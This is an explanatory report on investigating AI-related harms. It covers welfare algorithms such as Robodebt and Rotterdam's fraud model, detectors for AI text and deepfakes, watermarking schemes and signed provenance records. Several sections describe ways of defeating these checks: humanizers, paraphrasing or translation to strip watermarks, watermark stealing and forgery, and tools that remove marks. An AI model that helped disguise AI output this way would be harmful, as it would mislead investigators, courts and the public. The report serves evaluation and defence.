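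Robodebt used fixed rules rather than AI, although commentators often describe it as an AI scandal. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, for example, quotes a computing lecturer on poor people's chances of fighting "the AI systems working against them". CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI, but government data scientists warned that the data might not be good enough. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing the rules as "extremely rigid" because they stayed the same until a person changed them.

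Robodebt is an AI harm only if the definition of AI includes fixed rules. Even then, the label can lead investigators to look for biased training data, when the fault was in a calculation that anyone could check by hand. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* records that the commission did partly blame the automation, calling the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm".

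Robodebt's use of income averaging had been revealed long before the inquiry. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected the method in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued. A person who won at the tribunal's first level had one debt cancelled, but other claimants had little chance of learning why. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that raise important legal questions.

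Even a Royal Commission had so little direct evidence of who had known what that it had to rely on emails, briefs and other documents, according to its report. The commission recommended that departments state on their websites where they use automated decisions, and that they open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government agreed to draft a right to request meaningful information about automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

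### Obtaining the model: Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, as part of a series of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the code used to build the model, a list of inputs ranked by importance, and its own evaluations. After months of negotiation, it handed over the finished model, which the journalists could run themselves. No other city among the dozens they contacted gave them this level of access.

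Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found that the files behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the data, but the journalists decided that the public interest justified using it until publication. Without these records, they would have had to test the model on invented people alone.

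The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance, to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. It combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, an average of about 1,000 people a year. But 10% of 30,000 recipients would be 3,000, so the cut-off must have been stricter or the ranking must have covered fewer people.

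The journalists first compared the scores of real groups. In the notation of their test, a model treats two groups equally if

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

where d = 1 means that the model rates a person as high-risk and G is the person's group. A gap between women and men on this test might come from gender or from something that goes with it, such as age. For the second test they therefore made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and left every other input alone. Any difference in a person's two scores then came from the gender input.

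When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive a high-risk rating. Parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group in the real data, but the figure fell to 1.09 when the journalists changed only whether a person had one child, so most of the gap for parents came from other inputs. When they changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

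Such results prove that the model used these characteristics, but they cannot show whether its predictions were correct. The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations for the people in the data, so they could not compare error rates between groups. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have had about 880, and age was the model's most important input. The test covered only the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021.

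Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks had found that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, deliberately or not. If "accurate" refers to the share of correct picks, about 32% of the people the model sent for investigation would have broken a rule, and the other two-thirds would have done nothing wrong.

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had found similar bias. It had changed the model's inputs four times before withdrawing the model in 2021. But the city had also chosen people through random samples and themed investigations, such as one of all young men in one neighbourhood. An investigator would still need the city's record of how a particular person was selected to establish that the model picked them.

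### The argument from gaming

Agencies most often justify secrecy by saying that claimants who know how a system works will evade it. Some of the Dutch bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed made this argument, as British ministers have. It has some merit where a system relies on what claimants report about themselves. Once people in Michigan knew that "I needed the money" could lead to an accusation, they could choose a different answer. But in that case secrecy protected a bad rule, because it penalised people for an innocuous answer.

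The argument is weaker for characteristics people cannot change. In Rotterdam, being older lowers a claimant's risk score, but claimants have no control over their age, and few would learn Dutch to avoid a fraud check. Agencies can also add random checks, as some of the Dutch bodies do. Claimants cannot predict these checks, and agencies can use them to measure how common errors are among people the model would not have flagged.

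Agencies also have other reasons for secrecy. Confidentiality agreements kept much of MiDAS's logic secret, and some Dutch bodies worry that telling people about algorithms will increase distrust of the government. But once an investigation has closed, neither the risk of gaming nor a supplier's trade secrets justify hiding from a person that an algorithm selected them, because disclosing this doesn't reveal the algorithm's inputs or weights.

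## Judging from content alone whether AI made it

An investigator often has only the item itself, such as an anonymous letter or a voice message, because nobody kept records of how it was made or nobody will release them. Some AI companies put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into what their systems produce. Without one, the investigator has to rely on a detector or on an experienced reader or viewer.

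### How text detectors work

One kind of text detector measures how predictable the words are. A language model mostly picks words that it rates as probable, so its text tends to look predictable to other models too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest version, which runs a text through a model and averages the logarithm of each word's probability. A high average suggests that AI wrote the text. More complex versions also measure how much the predictability varies, because people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones. These detectors can mistake human writing for AI text because some people write predictably, especially in a second language.

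The other kind is a trained classifier. Its developers collect human and AI texts and adjust a neural network until it can tell them apart. The makers of Pangram, a commercial detector, pair human texts with closely matching AI ones so the network learns differences in style rather than topic. They also retrain it repeatedly on human texts that are hard for it to classify. Published descriptions of GPTZero, a rival product, differ on whether it measures predictability or uses a trained network, and outsiders cannot check because its code is secret.

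Both kinds produce a score, s, and somebody has to choose the threshold, τ, at which a text counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two resulting error rates as

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ | a human wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(s < τ | AI wrote the text)

Raising a detector's threshold for labeling text as AI-written reduces false accusations but misses more AI text. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in July 2023, six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy.

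### Accuracy on unedited text

The best current detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four AI models write counterparts. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre, and GPTZero at most 2.4%. An older open-source classifier flagged between 31% and 78%, so a result from an unnamed "AI detector" is very weak evidence. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds for flagging a passage on the same passages they used to measure error rates, which makes every detector look more accurate, but Pangram did about as well on longer passages when they fixed the threshold in advance.

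Epoch AI, a research group, tested three AI-text detectors at their default settings, using the versions available in June 2026. Of 495 human passages of about 500 words each, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. (A detector with no errors in 495 trials could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%.) When leading models wrote from a short prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages. But when the models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

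### Edited text and new models

Many documents combine a person's content with a model's wording. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on the period the abstracts came from, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI-written versions that the researchers had put through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. A scholar who uses AI to polish an abstract is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then runs it through a humanizer.

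The flags on polished abstracts correctly indicate that AI was involved, but a reader who takes them as proof that AI supplied the ideas makes a false attribution. Humanizers also differ in quality. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text disguised with another humanizer, StealthGPT.

Karr and colleagues also tested the abstracts as published. Neither detector flagged any from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–25, with rates of 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. The researchers see a risk that detectors are unfair to some fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the field's style alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and theologians may have used AI more.

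Detectors can also fail suddenly when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and wrote a new one from those. The researchers trained detectors on a company's earlier models, allowed them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on its next model. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23. Those two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

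Retraining helped only partly. A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors and counting a flag from any of them caught 98.6% of those rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human authors.

Nakajima and Mizuno then tried Pangram, which wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Epoch AI had tested the same version of Pangram, and it missed none of the AI text generated from plain prompts. The two tests used different models and different tasks, since a rewritten abstract keeps a human scientist's content and follows a journal's conventions. A detector's accuracy figure therefore applies only to the models and kinds of text it was tested on. A flag from a detector with a very low false positive rate is good evidence that a model shaped the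 wording, but a "human" verdict can be almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Human readers

Most people can't recognise AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50% to 52%, about the same as guessing. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

People who write with chatbots every day recognize AI text far better than people with little experience of doing so. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid five such daily users to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. The five users' majority vote was wrong about one article. Four people with little experience of writing with AI judged the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI articles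 and mislabeled 52% of the human ones as AI, while reporting high confidence.

A single expert is much less reliable than the panel. One of the five wrongly accused 23% of the human writers in the last round, and another caught none of the humanized articles. The models in the study date from 2024, and readers who know the words one model overuses may not recognise another's. But an experienced reader can point to the phrases behind a judgement, which gives the accused writer specific evidence to answer that a bare score does not provide.

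### Images, audio and video

Detectors for pictures and recordings are mostly trained classifiers as well. Many image generators enlarge a small internal version of the picture, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera would not produce. Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others check for unnatural changes between consecutive frames. Human analysts look for physical inconsistencies, such as lips that don't match the sound or impossible anatomy. They also search for the original footage, which can settle the question without analysing pixels.

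Detectors that do well in laboratory tests have done much worse on material found online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had reported as possible fakes during 2024. Its measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would give 0.5. Compared with older test sets, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and one video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

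The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which unclear recordings were fake. When the best image detector flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Newer generators have made the task harder. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to produce 2,420 clips of people speaking, and mixed them with 271 real ones. The best of nine published detectors reached an AUC of 0.70, and most were close to guessing. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test shows how poorly detectors trained on old data work on new generators, not the best performance possible. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from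 a single new generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average performance.

Volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes. Someone who called clips fake at random 24% of the time would have caught only 24% of the fakes, so the volunteers did better than chance, although the researchers call their result near chance. The volunteers caught just 25% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a real first frame, so they could not tell those clips from real footage. Several automatic detectors did fairly well on the same clips, with AUCs around 0.8, so people and software evidently respond to different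 traces.

### How far to trust a flag

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations if AI use is rare among the documents it checks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents are AI-made, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 180 documents correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 65% of its flags are right. The general formula is

P(AI | flag) = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

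where b is the base rate (the share of the documents that are AI-made), t is the share of AI documents the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 documents are AI-made, the same detector flags 1,800 correctly and 80 wrongly, so about 96% of its flags are right. An investigator who tests a document because its references turned out to be invented can trust a flag more than a university that screens every essay can, because a much larger share of the documents with invented references are AI-made.

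The false positive rate matters just as much. With 200 AI documents again, Pangram's rate of 0.02% from the abstracts test would produce about 2 false flags beside the 180 correct ones, so 99% of the flags would be correct. The 23 detectors run side by side would produce nearly 1,170 false flags and fewer than 200 correct ones, so about six in seven flags would be false.

The same arithmetic applies to documents a detector labels human. If 2,000 of 10,000 abstracts came from Muse-Glimmer and Pangram missed 79.8% of those 2,000, about 17% of the abstracts it labelled human would still be AI-made, compared with 20% of the full set.

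Some institutions already act on detector flags. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the NeurIPS conference used Pangram in 2026 to screen one track of submissions and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review. If Pangram's false positive rate on those papers was close to its rate on abstracts, nearly all 178 contained AI wording. The flags could not show whether a model or the authors had supplied the arguments.

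### Measuring a whole body of text

A researcher can estimate how many documents in a collection are AI-made without knowing which ones. In the first example, the detector flagged 278 of 10,000 documents, or 2.78%. If r is the share flagged, then r = b·t + (1 − b)·f, and solving for the base rate gives

b = (r − f) / (t − f) = (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%

Correcting the number of flags for the error rates gives the right total of 200 AI documents, even though 98 flags were false and 20 AI documents went unflagged. The calculation only requires that the error rates are known and apply to this collection.

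The frequency of a word can take the place of a detector's flag. Chatbots overuse certain words, so those words become more common in a literature as its authors adopt AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They extended each word's trend from 2018–2022 to predict how often it would appear in later papers if nobody used AI. If q is the share of papers that contain the word, and p is the share that would contain it in human or AI-assisted writing, the AI-assisted share β is

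β = (q − p_human) / (p_AI − p_human)

Nobody can directly observe p_AI, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives a minimum for β, the share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a predicted 33%, so the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. But an abstract isn't suspicious just for containing "these", since a third of abstracts would have contained it without AI.

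To produce an estimate rather than a minimum, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains such a word, so p_AI is close to 1. By this method, they estimated that AI had helped write or edit some part of 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts by December 2025. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

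Older estimates for 2024 were much lower than the 31% that Holzwarth and colleagues get for abstracts. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites a minimum of 13.5% for biomedical abstracts, and *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates just over 12% for papers worldwide. Most of the difference arises because the earlier studies used the raw gap in word frequency as their estimate, which is always too low.

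The weak point of the new estimate is the predicted human frequency. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, and others now avoid words such as "delve" because they look suspicious. A trend from 2018–2022 also becomes less reliable each year. The estimate is consistent with surveys, one of which found that over 70% of responding researchers used AI for writing in mid-2025. If about nine in ten papers involve AI, knowing that a particular paper does is of little use, and someone investigating a harmful error has to find out what the AI contributed.

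Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but Jabarian and Imas had independently measured Pangram's false positive rate on news at 0.08%. At that rate, fewer than 150 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be false. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the team checked by hand disclosed any use of AI, so relying on disclosures would have missed nearly all of the AI use.

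Detectors disagree more about how much AI contributed to a text than about whether it contributed at all. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on peer reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference. One detector classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human work refined by AI. The other put these shares at 5% and 61%. Their totals for any AI involvement, 56% and 66%, are much closer than their figures for full generation, so the reported share of "AI-written" reviews depends heavily on the choice of detector.

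### Which model wrote a text

Models also differ in style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on thousands of answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to the same set of prompts. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the words of an answer barely reduced the accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when the task was to tell apart four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

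Editing removes much of this signal. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier and less text to tell eight model families apart. The classifier was right 81% of the time on unedited answers. After another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. For pairs of related Llama models, accuracy was only 61% to 72% on unedited text, where guessing gives 50%.

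The classifier in these tests must choose from a fixed list of models, so it will name the wrong one if the true source isn't on the list. This limitation matters more in an investigation than in a laboratory. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another's output can take on its style, so a text in ChatGPT's style may come from a model that was trained on ChatGPT's output. The instructions a deployer gives a model can change its style too. A stylistic match is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which provider to ask for logs, but not for naming a provider in a finding.

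### Genuine material dismissed as AI

The possibility of fakes also makes it easier to deny something real. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI. News agencies and people in the crowd had their own photographs and videos showing that the crowd was real, which refuted the claim more convincingly than any detector could have. A private voice message or a video with one witness has no independent recordings to support it. The *DF26* volunteers called 24% of genuine clips fake, so people can believe a false denial even when the footage is good.

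Detectors can add to the problem by misclassifying both human and AI writing. Fortune (2023) reported that the writer Janelle Shane ran part of her own book through two detectors. One rated it "very likely to be AI-written" and the other "moderately likely". She then had ChatGPT rewrite a text in inflated literary language, and detectors rated that kind of writing as human. Current products make far fewer such errors, but people still use weak ones, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite evidence that detectors flag non-native English writers more often. For someone wrongly accused, earlier drafts and a file's revision history are usually a better defence than a second detector's verdict.

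### Detector results in court

American federal courts have no special rule for suspected deepfakes. Under Rule 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports on a survey of federal judges, released in March 2026, which found that an unsupported claim that a recording is fake would fail in most federal courtrooms.

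The draft Rule 901(c) in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) would divide the burden of proof. The party objecting to an item would first have to produce evidence from which a jury could find that it was a deepfake. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not approved the draft. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee chose in 2025 to hold it ready in case problems arise. The two-step test seems sensible because it stops a party from casting doubt on genuine evidence without offering any evidence, but a victim of a good fake may not be able to afford the expert needed for the first step.

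When a detector's result is offered as evidence, the court also has to judge whether the detector is reliable. A proposed Rule 707 would have held machine output offered without an expert to the standards for expert testimony. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggested that a party could meet those standards by explaining how the machine was trained and showing through validation studies that it has a low error rate. According to Mondaq, the committee did not advance the proposal at its meeting in May 2026, after receiving more than 70 written comments. It scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule is needed.

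An expert who relies on a detector must still satisfy the existing standards. A validation study can mislead a court even if it was done honestly. The video detectors that failed on *DF26* had excellent results on older fakes. To judge whether a low error rate applies to a disputed recording, a court would need to know which generators the study covered, when it was done, and whether anyone has compressed or edited the recording.

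## Watermarks and provenance records

Detectors provide only a guess based on style, which changes with every new model. A provider can prepare better evidence in advance by hiding a watermark in its model's output or attaching a provenance record, a signed note on how the file was made. An investigator can use this evidence only if the provider added it and someone with the right tool is willing to check for it.

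### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a program then draws one at random, favouring high scores. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed biasing this draw. Their method, as *BiMark* (2025) describes it, uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the draw. The split changes from word to word, so no word is always green and readers don't notice the bias.

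Someone who holds the key can later rebuild the list for each position and count the green tokens. The test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text without the watermark, about γT tokens are green by luck, and the square root gives the typical deviation from that number.

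In a passage of 200 tokens (about 150 words), with half the vocabulary on the green list, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the count is 130, the z-score is 4.2, which an unmarked text would reach only about once in 90,000 tries. If somebody then rewrites part of the passage and the count falls to 115, the z-score drops to 2.1, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 60 tries. That is too weak to accuse anyone, especially if the investigator has tested dozens of documents.

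These odds are also slightly too favourable. The z-test approximates the true distribution of green tokens, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that its false positive rate at this length is higher than the theoretical rate. The exact binomial odds for the two examples are about 1 in 75,000 and 1 in 50.

Text length affects detection as much as editing does. A 50-token excerpt from the original passage, with the same 65% share of green tokens, would also score only 2.1. Developers can strengthen the mark by favouring green tokens more heavily, but this makes the text worse, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains.

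### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text leaves the model's scores alone. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and lets a secret key choose among them in a knockout tournament. Each candidate gets a value of 0 or 1, which Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, writes as

g = hash(key, preceding tokens, candidate) mod 2

A hash turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. In each pair, a candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The winners go on to another round, which uses a different key.

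Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that could equally well describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the program runs a single round with two candidates, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" is then chosen unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After other preceding words, the key will give "grey" the higher value or give both words the same value, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time. But 62.5% of the chosen words now have a value of 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The detector recomputes the values for a whole passage and checks their average.

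If the model had been 90% sure of one word, the figure would be only 54.5%, and if it had been certain, there would be no signal. Watermarks are therefore weak wherever the wording is nearly fixed, as in computer code, arithmetic and short factual answers.

### How often the test finds the mark

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, added SynthID-Text to two open-weight models with Google's public code and had each model answer 500 open-ended questions. They set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would be flagged. The test found the mark in 39% of 200-token passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On programming problems, it did little better than guessing, and 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

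Companies report higher figures for newer methods. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's textGrain was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at the same 1% false positive target. OpenAI said rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports 91% to 95% at 256 tokens, with a stricter false positive target of 0.1%. These tests used different models and texts, and each company tested its own method. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest available detector, so their figures may be too low for the systems that companies run. The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published no error rates for its mark by mid-August.

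As with detectors, a negative result can be weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If a 200-token letter is equally likely to have come from a person or from a model that watermarks its text, a test with a 39% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises the probability that the model wrote it from 50% to about 97% when it finds a watermark. When it finds none, the probability falls only to 38%.

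### Editing and removal

OpenAI also measured how replacing words with synonyms affects detection. In 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper. Nemecek and colleagues review earlier studies of other methods, which had similar results. Watermarks tend to survive light edits if enough of the original tokens remain, but paraphrasing by a second model greatly weakens them, and translation destroys them.

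Better engineering can make watermarks harder to remove but probably can't prevent removal. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) treats it as settled that no text watermark can withstand an opponent who keeps adapting. The underlying proof assumes that the opponent can rewrite the text and judge the quality of the rewrites, which anyone with a second language model can now roughly do.

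Some people want to remove watermarks. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, a tool advertised as removing it received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. A fraudster who knows about watermarks will rewrite the text or use an unmarked model, while an office worker who pastes an answer into a report will leave the watermark in place. A count of marked texts would therefore overrepresent careless use and miss much of the deliberate harm.

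### Marks that point the wrong way

A genuine watermark can lead to a false attribution. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a blackmailer writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the test will point to Claude even though a person made up the threat. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives a more ordinary case, in which a press office has Claude tidy or translate a press release its staff wrote. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark is much weaker and often undetectable.

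A second problem is that a watermark can survive a small edit that makes the text harmful. Somebody could take a marked answer about a medicine, change the dose and publish the result. Nearly every token would still match the key, so the test would attribute the text to the model even though a person had supplied the harmful dose. An investigator who finds a mark should look for the original answer before blaming the model for a particular sentence.

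Forgers can also learn to imitate a mark. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that someone without the key could query a marked model, work out enough of its hidden watermarking rules, and produce new text that passed the test. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They mainly attacked green-list schemes on open models, so the result does not carry over directly to the marks in Claude or ChatGPT. A European Commission study of marking techniques (2026) includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among its criteria for reliability. In a serious case, a watermark match should have independent support, such as the provider's log of the conversation.

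### Images and sound

Pictures and recordings have more room for a mark than text does, because a program can alter thousands of pixels or sound samples without anyone noticing. SynthID's image version uses one neural network to make tiny changes across the whole picture and another to recognise them. Developers train both networks on cropped, compressed and recoloured pictures so that the pattern survives ordinary handling. For audio, SynthID converts the sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, adds a pattern to that picture, and converts it back into sound.

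OpenAI, which puts SynthID marks into its images and audio, warns that compression, cropping, noise or format conversion can degrade them, and that some clips may be too short for detection. Deliberate attacks do more damage. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner cut the detection rate of the most resistant image marks they tested to 43%, without access to the detector. Müller and colleagues copied a mark from a single AI image onto unrelated pictures, including real ones, in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025). They attacked a kind of mark that sits in the random noise from which a generator starts, not SynthID. A forger who can do this could make a detector label a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI-made.

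### Signed records

A provenance record is stored alongside the content rather than within it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies present its records to users as Content Credentials. A record can show which tool produced a file and when, whether AI generated the file, and which earlier files were used to make it.

The software that creates or edits the file also creates the record. It computes a hash of the content, which acts as a fingerprint, and bundles this with hashes of the statements. It signs the bundle with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a company, such as OpenAI, Adobe or a camera maker. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later alters the content without updating the record, its hash no longer matches the one in the record and the check fails.

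A valid record is strong evidence that a particular company's tool recorded certain information about this exact file. It doesn't usually identify the user, and the information is only as reliable as the tool. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. An AI image signed this way would have looked like an authentic photograph, and the more people trusted the record, the less likely they would have been to investigate further.

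A missing provenance record proves very little about a file's origin. Most files never had one, and taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. OpenAI lists several innocent reasons its checking tool can find nothing in one of the company's own images, including that the image was downloaded, converted or uploaded to a website. The company therefore uses both provenance records, which hold more detail, and watermarks, which are more likely to stay with the image.

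### What platforms do with the records

Most people see a suspicious picture or video on a social platform, after the platform has processed the file. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to eight large platforms. The video was made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and its file carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told users the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open.

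In a larger test the same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% of them. Meta and Google failed to label some content from their own generators. All these companies had promised to use provenance standards, so the failures came more from how platforms handled the files than from the technology for signing them.

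Platforms may have improved since then, but these results show why an investigator should try to get the original file from the person who made or first received it. A copy saved from a social feed may have lost its provenance record, and the lack of a label there is not evidence that the picture is real.

### Which systems carry marks, and who can check

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks that apply worldwide. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone can use Anthropic's tool to check a file's provenance records, but only some business customers and approved organisations, such as regulators, police, news media and researchers, can check text for a watermark.

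In October, OpenAI began adding watermarks to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, according to Rijo. A letter written with ChatGPT in London would therefore normally have no watermark. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API can turn watermarking on, but it is off by default. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for approval to use the text detector, while anyone can check an image or audio file. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and its SynthID watermarks also cover images, audio and video, according to United Nations University.

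Whether a text is marked also depends on when it was written. Anthropic began marking text from Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 between late September and early November 2026, so anything those models wrote that summer is unmarked.

Outsiders can hardly confirm a developer's statement that its model's output is watermarked. Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said was watermarked, to finish sentences with a word chosen at random from a short list, usually of fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding words, changing those words should shift the model's choices in a consistent way. A published version of this test found no such shift in ten set-ups. A redesigned version found one, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand.

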